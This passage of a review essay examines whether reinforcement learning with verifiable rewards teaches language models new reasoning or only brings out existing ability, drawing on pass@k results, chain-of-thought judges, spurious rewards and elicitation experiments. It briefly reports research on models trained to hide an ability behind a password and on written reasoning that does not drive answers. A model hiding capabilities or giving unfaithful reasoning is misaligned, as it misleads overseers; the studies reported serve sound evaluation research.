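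| Benchmark (30 problems each) | Model | At least one right answer | At least one approved chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 26 | 15 |
| AIME 2024 | Trained | 27 | 23 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 23 | 9 |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 26 | 23 |

The base model solved 49 problems, but it answered nine of them correctly only once in 1,024 attempts, about as often as blind guessing would. The judge rejected the reasoning in all nine cases. In one, the base model wrote a computer program and, without running it, gave 259 as its output. Blind guessing can't explain some of the other rejected answers. On one 2025 problem, the base model reached the right number 160 times, but the judge approved none of its chains of thought. The model must have used either a shortcut or a sound idea that it wrote down badly.

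The trained model also reached many right answers through reasoning the judge didn't approve. It answered one 2024 problem correctly 1,010 times with only 48 approved chains, and another 483 times with only one. A single approval among 483 could easily be the judge's mistake, and a model with more right answers gives the judge more chances to make one. But the gap between the two models doesn't depend on such cases, because on 11 of the 60 problems the trained model had more than 50 approved chains and the base model had none.

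The gap closed on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve the problems with approved reasoning if it had enough attempts, perhaps because they are easy or because it had seen them in pretraining. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions with free-form answers, whereas DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. Wen and colleagues also found no clear gap at large k on AIME between a distilled 7B model and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which was trained from it. Their positive result in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems.

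### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

RLVR never rewards the chain itself, so it isn't obvious why training should improve it. Wen and colleagues offer a short argument. For a given problem, let p be the probability that the model writes a correct chain, α the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed one does. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, GRPO's push of (reward − μ)/σ, with σ the standard deviation of the rewards, therefore averages

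(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct chains, and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed ones.

Training makes correct chains more likely if they reach the right answer more often than flawed chains do (α > β). Suppose 10% of chains are correct (p = 0.1), and the right answer comes from 90% of correct chains (α = 0.9) and 5% of flawed ones (β = 0.05). The average advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages a chain, is then +2.2 for correct chains and −0.25 for flawed ones.

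Besides large groups, the argument needs each group to contain both right and wrong answers, and it needs α to exceed β. Wen and colleagues expect pretraining to make α exceed β, but they accept that this can fail when a model has a bias that leads to right answers through wrong steps. Even when α does exceed β, it does so only on average, so a particular flawed shortcut will also gain probability if it succeeds more often than the model's typical output. Something like this seems to happen in practice. When Wen and colleagues reran DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most of the training problems correctly almost every time, yet for the median problem the judge approved only about 70 percent of the right answers. Once every output for a problem passes, GRPO has no signal left to fix the rest.

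A sceptic can accept this whole argument, because it describes how training moves probability from flawed chains to correct ones that the model already samples. If p is zero in practice, training has no correct chains to make more likely. Wen and colleagues also concede that the argument guarantees nothing about problems outside the training set. Any of those that became newly solvable would have to do so through spillover from the training problems.

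### What reading the chains by hand found

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, and read every chain that led to a right answer. The base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23 of its 25.

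For AIME24, Yue and colleagues removed problems that looked guessable. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without writing any reasoning, and dropped those it got right only occasionally. That left 18 of the 30 problems, and on these the pass@k curves behaved much as before. The base model solved 7 of the 18 only rarely. Yue and colleagues set one of these aside because skipped steps made the reasoning hard to judge, and found a valid chain of reasoning for 5 of the other 6. The trained model had a valid chain for 4 of its 6 rarely solved problems.

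This result and that of Wen and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. GSM8K is easy, and Wen and colleagues also found no lasting gap on easier benchmarks. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, which leaves much less room for luck than 1,024. On AIME24, Yue and colleagues' filter removed the problems where lucky answers were most likely, whereas Wen and colleagues kept all 30. If we apply the same 5 percent cut-off to the gpt-oss-120b verdicts on AIME24, the 32B base model has 17 rarely solved problems and an approved chain on only 7 of them.

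The two groups also hold chains to different standards. One base-model chain that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns the possessions of a town's 900 residents. The model writes 1924 instead of 2024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so the final answer is right. A reader checking whether the model found the method would pass this chain, but a judge told to fail any calculation error should reject it. On the same problem, gpt-oss-120b approved the chains for 8 of the 32B base model's 21 right answers and for about half of the trained model's 928. The method probably matters more than the arithmetic when deciding whether an ability was already there, which favours the lenient standard. But that standard would also pass many of the trained model's rejected chains.

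### How far to trust the judge

CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as the judge's ability to detect errors. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this by introducing known errors into 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues mainly used approved 90 percent of the intact solutions and 92 percent of those with one number altered in the middle. It also approved 71 percent of those whose only error was a wrong final answer. Two larger judges rejected most of the solutions with wrong final answers but were no better at detecting the altered numbers. Wen and colleagues cite agreement between judges as support, but this is weak evidence because two judges that both rely mainly on the final answer will agree.

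This doesn't invalidate the AIME result. These solutions ran to thousands of tokens, and one altered number is a mild fault at that length. Qwen2.5-32B's chains typically have fewer than a thousand tokens, and their errors are often blatant. Judges catch many of those errors. Qwen3.6, one of the larger judges, approved 62 percent of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95 percent from newer ones. So most rejections of the base model's chains were probably correct. Approvals are less reliable, and this favors the trained model in particular, because its errors are fewer and subtler, as Wen and colleagues report. The real gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

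Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring a judge to approve the chain of reasoning lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The newer models may guess less, or the judges may miss their mistakes. *Steepest Paths First* (2026), which used a newer judge, did find a difference between a starting model and its trained version. On answers alone, the starting model scored 90.4 percent at k = 256 and the trained model 90.8 percent. But on 50 hard problems, the trained model had an approved chain for 56 percent and the starting model for 46 percent. That difference is only five problems, and another trained model in the same comparison also scored 46 percent.

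Missing steps are especially hard to judge. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model draws a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejects the step, but language models acting as judges accept it, apparently because they fill in the rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a related weakness in OpenAI's o4-mini, which missed errors more often in steps that described a procedure in words than in steps with concrete mathematical expressions.

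It isn't always clear whether a solution's reasoning should pass. On a MATH-500 problem that asks for the maximum of an expression in x and y, Qwen2.5-32B tried only the point x = 1, y = −1 and gave the value there, 1/4, which is correct. Wen and colleagues' judge failed the solution for not showing that no other point gives a larger value, though a contestant short of time might well have written the same thing.

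### Written reasoning that does not drive the answer

Even a flawless chain doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes two measures, causal importance and sufficiency. To measure causal importance, the experimenter cuts the chain off at each token in turn, forces the model to answer, and compares the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the probabilities hardly differ, the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to write. To measure sufficiency, the experimenter removes the answer from the chain and gives the chain to a second model, once with the question and once without it. If the second model gives the same answer both times, the chain contains enough to determine the answer.

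In the main experiment, reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned 3B Qwen model lowered causal importance on 19 of 40 mostly puzzle-like tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without written reasoning worked about as well as training it with written reasoning. Where at least one measure ended high, training with written reasoning gave a final accuracy 18 points higher.

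On low-scoring tasks, judging the chain doesn't test the reasoning that produced the answer. A model might learn to work out the answer internally and attach vague text to it, and CoT-Pass@K would then count a real gain as guessing. This is probably less of a problem in competition mathematics, because long calculations are hard to do without writing them down, and causal importance did rise on the study's advanced geometry task. Experimenters can also reduce the problem through training. Imitating as few as 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised both measures substantially. Adding either measure to the reward did the same without reducing accuracy.

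### Tasks that resist guessing

Researchers can do without a judge on programming tasks. A model is very unlikely to guess a program that passes a thorough set of tests, so plain pass@k is a fair measure there. If the tests cover too few cases, a wrong program can still pass by handling only those.

Results on programming conflict. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook trained ones on programming as well, so guessing can't fully explain the crossovers. Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model up to 1,024 samples on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead on the version they tested, and its lead at large sample counts came entirely from medium and hard problems. Starting from a distilled model doesn't explain the disagreement,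 because DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues tested, did too. The training recipe may matter more, but the two groups used different starting models in their programming experiments, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the starting model.

Formal proofs leave even less room for error. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of the reasoning, not just the result. A model may still find a short proof by luck, but the proof will be valid. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested formal proofs. Running both models on the same formal statements, with a thousand or more samples each, would rule out lenient judging and right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

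## Giving the starting model its best chance

A gain from training is the difference between two scores, so underestimating the starting model makes the gain look larger than it is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model in many RLVR papers, scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training, whereas the SimpleRL-Zoo project measured 63.6 percent. Shao and colleagues' training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 78.5 percent, a gain of 29 points over the first baseline but 15 over the second.

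Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that several popular papers reported for their starting models with official figures and standardised evaluations. Some of the trained models scored below the standard result for the model they started from. The minimum requirement Chandak, Goel and Prabhu set is that a trained model should beat its starting model when the starting model gets a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training. One weakness of their comparison is that they didn't rerun the trained models under the better settings, which might have raised those scores too. A fair test would run both models under the same set of settings and compare their best results.

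### Grading, prompts and examples

The easiest control is to grade the existing outputs again. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used two graders on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The strict one required the right answer inside the tags used in training, and the lenient one ignored the tags. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while the share of outputs with tags rose from 9 to 53 percent. Lenient accuracy changed much less, so most of this early gain came from putting answers inside the tags. Another 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

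The prompt also affects the starting model's score. A chat template is the fixed text placed around a question for a model that has learned to hold conversations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official template substantially lowered the scores of the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If an experimenter uses the template both before and after training, part of the gain may come from the model getting used to it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that Shao and colleagues raised its score considerably with meaningless placeholder text.

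They also made several models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2, so the same prompt can't give every model its best chance. A prescribed opening helps less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright" raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 13.2 percent on AIME, a gain about a third as large as the one from training.

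Solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot prompting") can do more, because they show the model both the answer format and the expected level of detail. On GSM8K, they raised one base model's accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, compared with 76.0 percent after training.

A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model solved examples and writing the start of its answer for it worked moderately well, and steering (adding a vector to the model's activations) was ineffective. When prompts fail, it is worth trying more intensive methods, such as fine-tuning.

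### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RLVR only makes a base model's likely outputs more likely, a sampler that does the same should produce a similar gain. Karan and Du (2025) built such a sampler in *Reasoning with Sampling*, and it needs no training or answer key. It raises the probability p(x) that the base model gives to a whole output x to a power α, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. They used α = 4, so if one output was twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as probable.

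Lowering the temperature also sharpens the probabilities, but one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with a total probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to two with 0.3 each. Sampling token by token with the same power gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so it picks A only 16 percent of the time. Sharpening whole outputs gives B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ instead, so it picks A 61 percent of the time. Sharpening whole outputs therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that leads to many less likely ones.

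Rescaling exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible outputs, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two outputs at a time:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and sample everything after it again.
3. Divide p(x)^α for the new version by p(x)^α for the old one, and correct this ratio for how readily the sampler proposes each version from the other. Accept the new version if the result is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the result.
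4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

They compared this "power sampling" with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. HumanEval, the second benchmark in the table, has 164 short programming tasks. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
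| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 86 percent of the gain from training for both Qwen models. It beat GRPO on programming, although the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The Phi results are weak evidence about RLVR in general, because training barely improved that model even on mathematics. With k samples per problem on MATH-500, power sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k, so it did not lose variety as GRPO did.

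Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at an average output length of 679 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that a benchmark run takes roughly as much computation as generating the outputs for one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings it would be about 88 for outputs ten times as long. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reduces the computation by resampling mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token.

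Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results. Power sampling raised the scores of three base models on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which left them about 10 points below their trained versions. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0 to 16.7 percent on the 2024 problems, where the trained model scored 26.7 percent. The sampler also handled long outputs poorly, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent.

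The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, and in the table, lowering the temperature alone accounts for more than half of the recovered gain on MATH-500 for the Qwen models. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Sharpening makes the base model's likely solutions even more likely, so a wrong solution that starts out twice as probable as the right one ends up 16 times as probable. The most likely solution is usually right for easy problems but often wrong for AIME problems. The AIME results are therefore decent evidence that RLVR does more than sharpen, at least within Zhang and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens.

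### Training with random or wrong rewards

Very light training requires more resources than the other controls. It can be kept light by weakening the reward, using few examples or training few parameters. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and weakened the reward by replacing the check for a correct answer with progressively worse ones.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
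|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards that carried no information about correctness produced almost three quarters of the full gain. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually improved little or got worse with these rewards.

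Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65 percent of its solutions even though it could not run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. After training with the random or wrong rewards, at least 90 percent of its solutions contained code. The Llama models and the base version of OLMo 2 rarely or never wrote code. An instruction-tuned OLMo 2 almost always did, but it was less accurate with code than without it.

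Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If the model had used code every time but been no more accurate with it, it would have scored about 61 percent, and with random rewards it reached 70.8. Shao and colleagues also found that the model repeated itself less. With correct rewards, the share of solutions using code rose, then fell as solutions in words became more accurate, which suggests that those rewards taught the model something further.

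Random rewards push each output up as often as down, so it is odd that they have any consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute this to "clipping", GRPO's limit on how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 gets no further push beyond 0.012, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. Because the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, training drifts towards what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a far simpler setting. Given two equally good actions, GRPO came to prefer whichever had been more probable at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

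The weak baseline also inflates these gains. Against SimpleRL-Zoo's figure of 63.6 percent for the starting model, the coin-toss model gained 7 points rather than 21, and the model rewarded for boxing its answers, which scored 63.2 percent, gained nothing. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Had Qwen seen the test problems?

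Qwen's gains may come partly from having memorized the test problems. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6 percent of the problems correctly, against 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can hardly do that unless it has seen the problems, and it may well have seen the answers too. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, the weaker rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

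Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, so it wasn't only reciting answers, although it stopped writing code when the problems were set in a different story. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues against contamination, because the datasets used for its own training runs do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But that doesn't show whether the model had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, adds a third account, in which stronger models gain from random rewards whatever their family and the bias from clipping is too small to explain these gains, but it calls the question open.

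Qwen seems almost certain to have seen much of MATH-500. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from memorised problems, and the code habit could also contribute. Contamination makes the benchmark unreliable for judging whether RLVR adds reasoning, because the gain may be recall, and so may the success of a prompt or sampler that reproduces it. Using problems written after the starting model's training data ended avoids this.

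### One example, thirteen parameters

In Shao and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500 when trained on a single problem with its correct answer, and 29.1 when trained on the full dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced this one-problem method. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects improved them more. One problem can't teach a model chemistry, so the model must already have had the knowledge. But the method often brought no gain when Shao and colleagues tried it on other model families. *Mirage or Method?* links such contradictory findings to how well the model already suits the task.

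Other groups limit the number of parameters that training may change. The usual tool is an adapter called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices, so that W′ = W + AB. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below that. Their adapter splits W into its main directions, U, Σ and V, and trains only a short list of numbers v that set how to recombine them:

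W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where the matrices P are random and fixed. Many layers can share the same v, so the total can be as low as one parameter.

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. Training an adapter of the same size to imitate written solutions reached only 83 percent. But elsewhere in the paper, they list the same model before this training at 88.2 percent, a figure taken from SimpleRL-Zoo, and a 13-parameter version at 91.8 percent. By those figures, the gain is less than 4 points.

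The averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an adapter with 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gain from full training, and one with 196 recovered 87 percent. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning, 196 parameters recovered 29 percent of the gain and 100,000 recovered 80 percent. On AIME 2024, the 100,000-parameter adapter scored 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for full training. The smallest adapters worked better on the model that already had more training.

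Other results with small adapters vary. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between the starting model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched trained models on MATH-500 and GSM8K with adapters of 0.27 to 0.49 percent of the parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.3 percent is still 21 million parameters, and these adapters learned by copying a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. On a set of logic puzzles, *Structure Over Scale* (2026) got 11.8 percent with a small LoRA, 19.1 percent with full training, and 20.6 percent with a small adapter that had a different structure. It ran each method only once, so the order of the last two could easily change.

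### What a small intervention proves

The argument from all these results is that a tiny intervention can't carry much information, so if it restores the gain, the starting model must already have had the ability. The first half is sound, since the adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208 bits. An AIME answer takes about 10 bits, so the adapter could store at most about 20 answers.

The second half doesn't always follow. A program with a plus sign where it needs a minus may fail every test, and changing that one character makes it pass them all. The program already contained nearly the whole method, but no input would have made it work. A model might likewise get every step of a procedure right except one, which it always gets wrong. A few bits could correct that step, and the model would then solve problems it had never solved under any prompt. So when a small intervention works,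 it shows that most of the parts were present, but not that they already worked together. Only success with unchanged weights shows that, so prompting and sampling are stronger evidence than even the lightest training.

Zhang and colleagues found that the base model and the trained model prefer different tokens at about 4 percent of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions recovered 90.5 percent of the gain on AIME. Making the base model commit to its own first choice at the same kind of position recovered only about half. The trained model's choices therefore added a small amount of information that the base model's first choices lacked.

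An experimenter can also give the model information without noticing, most easily through a checker. Using a checker to pick one of k outputs supplies up to log₂ k bits. At k = 1,024, that is 10 bits, enough to specify a whole AIME answer. If an experimenter samples a base model 1,024 times and keeps whatever passes, the checker may have contributed as much as the model. Power sampling avoids this because it uses only the base model's own probabilities. But training on a single example can bring in far more information than its one answer contains, because eight outputs per round over 300 rounds would give 2,400 verdicts of up to one bit each.

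Even when rewards are random, the instruction given to a model can influence what it learns. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results differed sharply.

### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information directly. They take the model's loss on each training answer just before it learns from that answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave the answer, in bits. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

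EDL = (sum of the losses during training) − n × (average loss on new examples after training).

If four answers take 6, 3, 1.5 and 1 bits to encode as training proceeds, and new answers take 1 bit each afterwards, the model has absorbed 11.5 − 4 = 7.5 bits of usable information. For random labels, the figure is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

The measure helps explain why one example can improve a model's performance so much. *Bits That Count* reports that, when a capability is elicited rather than taught, a few bits of information from a single example often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of reply is wanted, and the model then applies that choice to every later question. When a model is being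 taught a task that requires many separate facts, it can't generalise until it has met most of them, so the information it absorbs per example tends to rise at first and fall only later.

This measure is the most promising way to tell new reasoning from existing ability, but it has limits. Donoway and colleagues define it for training on given answers, so anyone applying it to RLVR must first decide what counts as an answer. It also depends on the training algorithm, since a different learning rate can give a different number of bits. And unless the experimenter scores only the answer itself, the measure includes an early burst of information that the model absorbs from learning the answer format, which has nothing to do with reasoning.

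Limits on examples or parameters are even cruder. One example may be a single number and another a ten-page proof. The effect of a parameter limit depends on the model and, as the puzzle results suggest, on the shape of the adapter. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and that larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. Under a fixed limit, the same skill could therefore count as elicited in a large model and taught in a small one.

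A limit on training can still be meaningful if the experimenter fixes it in advance and tests it on models whose abilities are known. That amount of training should bring out an ability that someone has deliberately hidden, as in Hofstätter and colleagues' password experiments, but it should not produce the skill in a comparable model that never learned it. Few of the experiments above include the second test. Shao and colleagues came closest when they trained Llama and OLMo models with the same random rewards they used on Qwen. Those models did not improve, which is better evidence that Qwen's gain came from its pretraining than the size of the gain is.

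## Showing that the starting model never produces a solution

The clearest support for the sampling claim would be a problem that the trained model solves regularly and the starting model never solves. In practice, "never" means "not in the samples drawn", so we need to know which success rates a run of failures rules out.

### What zero successes prove

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, we set this to 0.05 and solve for p:

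p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n failures and no successes, the success probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success probability |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 0.023 |
| 1,024 | 0.003 |
| 8,192 | 0.0004 |
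| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Sun and colleagues found zero successes in 128 samples from their starting model on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria. That result is still compatible with solving a puzzle once in 50 attempts. Excluding a success probability of one in a million takes about three million samples for a single problem, or six billion tokens if each output has 2,000. Wu and colleagues used at most 16,384 samples in *The Invisible Leash*.

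The confidence level applies to each problem separately. For the limits on 100 unsolved problems to all hold at once with the same confidence, an experimenter has to replace the 3 with ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6. This raises the limit at 1,024 samples from 0.003 to about 0.007.

The limit also holds only for the prompt, sampler and token limit in use, which is why the prompting controls should come first. It applies to outputs that pass the checker, which may differ from correct outputs. When Wu and colleagues tested a distilled 1.5B model on puzzles, the checker often rejected its answers because of their format. For example, the model put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. If a checker rejects every correct answer for its format, we can't learn anything about the model's reasoning even from three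 million failures.

### Choosing problems because the model failed them

The rule of three works if the experimenter picks the problem before seeing any results. Most experimenters instead run both models on a benchmark and then single out the problems that the starting model missed. Suppose a model has a 0.03 probability of solving each of 1,000 problems on any one attempt. With 128 attempts per problem, it will fail every attempt on about 20 of them by chance. For each of those 20, the rule of three puts the success probability below 0.023, when it is actually 0.03.

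Selection can make two identical models look different. If both models have a 0.005 probability of solving each of 1,000 problems on a single sample, then with 128 samples per problem, about 249 problems will appear "gained" (solved only by the second model) and another 249 "lost" (solved only by the first).

The remedy is to use one batch of samples only to pick the problems, then draw a new batch from both models and report only the new results. In the first example, the starting model would solve 19 or 20 of the 20 problems it had supposedly never solved when given a fresh batch of 128 samples.

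Shan Yang did this for the physics gains mentioned earlier. Each gain rested on only eight failures by the starting model, which are compatible with a success probability of almost one in three, so many of the gains were bound to disappear. In the main group of 121 problems, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more samples per problem. Another 22 stopped being gains when Yang generated the outputs again, and in nine the two models' answers differed only in form. On the remaining three, the trained model had done physics that its starting model had not.

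A check that takes less compute is to count gains in both directions. Under a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang's trained models solved 128 problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts, but the starting models solved 153 that the trained models had failed in all eight. Yang therefore subtracts the second kind of gain from the first, and finds that newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to a trained model's accuracy on any of four test sets. The main physics set excluded problems that one model never solved, which limits how many gains could appear, but a harder set of 671 problems without this filter gave much the same result.

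The same check supports the 33 gains in *AuXSpec*, which came with only one loss. If luck had produced the gains, there should have been a similar number of losses. But the starting model might still be able to solve any particular one of the 33, because a model with a success probability of about 0.012 could plausibly fail 256 times in a row.

Early checkpoints give a rough idea of how much luck contributes. Wu and colleagues followed a training run on the same distilled 1.5B model and drew 256 samples per problem at each checkpoint. After 30 steps, the model had "gained" 13 of the 675 competition problems in OlympiadBench and "lost" 22. Thirty steps are unlikely to have taught it to solve 13 new problems, so much of this is probably noise. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, an imbalance too large to be noise.

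### ProRL and the tasks it was said to unlock

ProRL is the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if training goes on long enough. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the training, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds, and 10,000 instruction-following tasks. The training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on Nvidia's 32 GPUs.

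Long training usually makes a model's outputs less varied, so Nvidia included several measures to counter this. It sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and set the upper clipping limit at 40 percent, which lets rare tokens gain more probability in each update. It also kept a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. Over the eight training runs, when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, Nvidia replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer held the model close to where it had started.

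The puzzles and the programming tasks gave partial credit, for example for the share of tests a program passed. A model that never fully solves a task can still get a useful signal from partial credit, because some failed attempts score higher than others. The gain was largest on the puzzles, at 54.8 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in mathematics and 13.9 in programming.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who introduced ProRL in 2025, argued that it expands the set of problems a model can solve, especially where the starting model is weak. Wu and colleagues then retested tasks that the ProRL team had identified as hard for the starting model. They clarified the formatting instructions, fixed answers that were correct but badly formatted, and drew many more samples. The table gives pass@k in percent for four of the tasks.

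| Task | Model | k = 1 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | Starting | 0.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 (8,192) |
| | ProRL | 18.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Colouring a graph with 20 nodes | Starting | 0.0 | 24.7 | 40.6 | 90.1 (4,096) |
| | ProRL | 88.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding the rule that changes a row of digits | Starting | 1.0 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 57.0 (2,048) |
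| | ProRL | 4.0 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 68.0 |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | Starting | 2.4 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 34.5 (16,384) |
| | ProRL | 9.7 | 29.4 | 36.6 | 49.2 |

On the dice task, the starting model solved no problems with up to four samples each and all of them with 8,192. Someone who stopped at four samples would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The graph-colouring result is nearly as clear, although going from almost no success on the first attempt to 88 percent is a very large improvement in practice.

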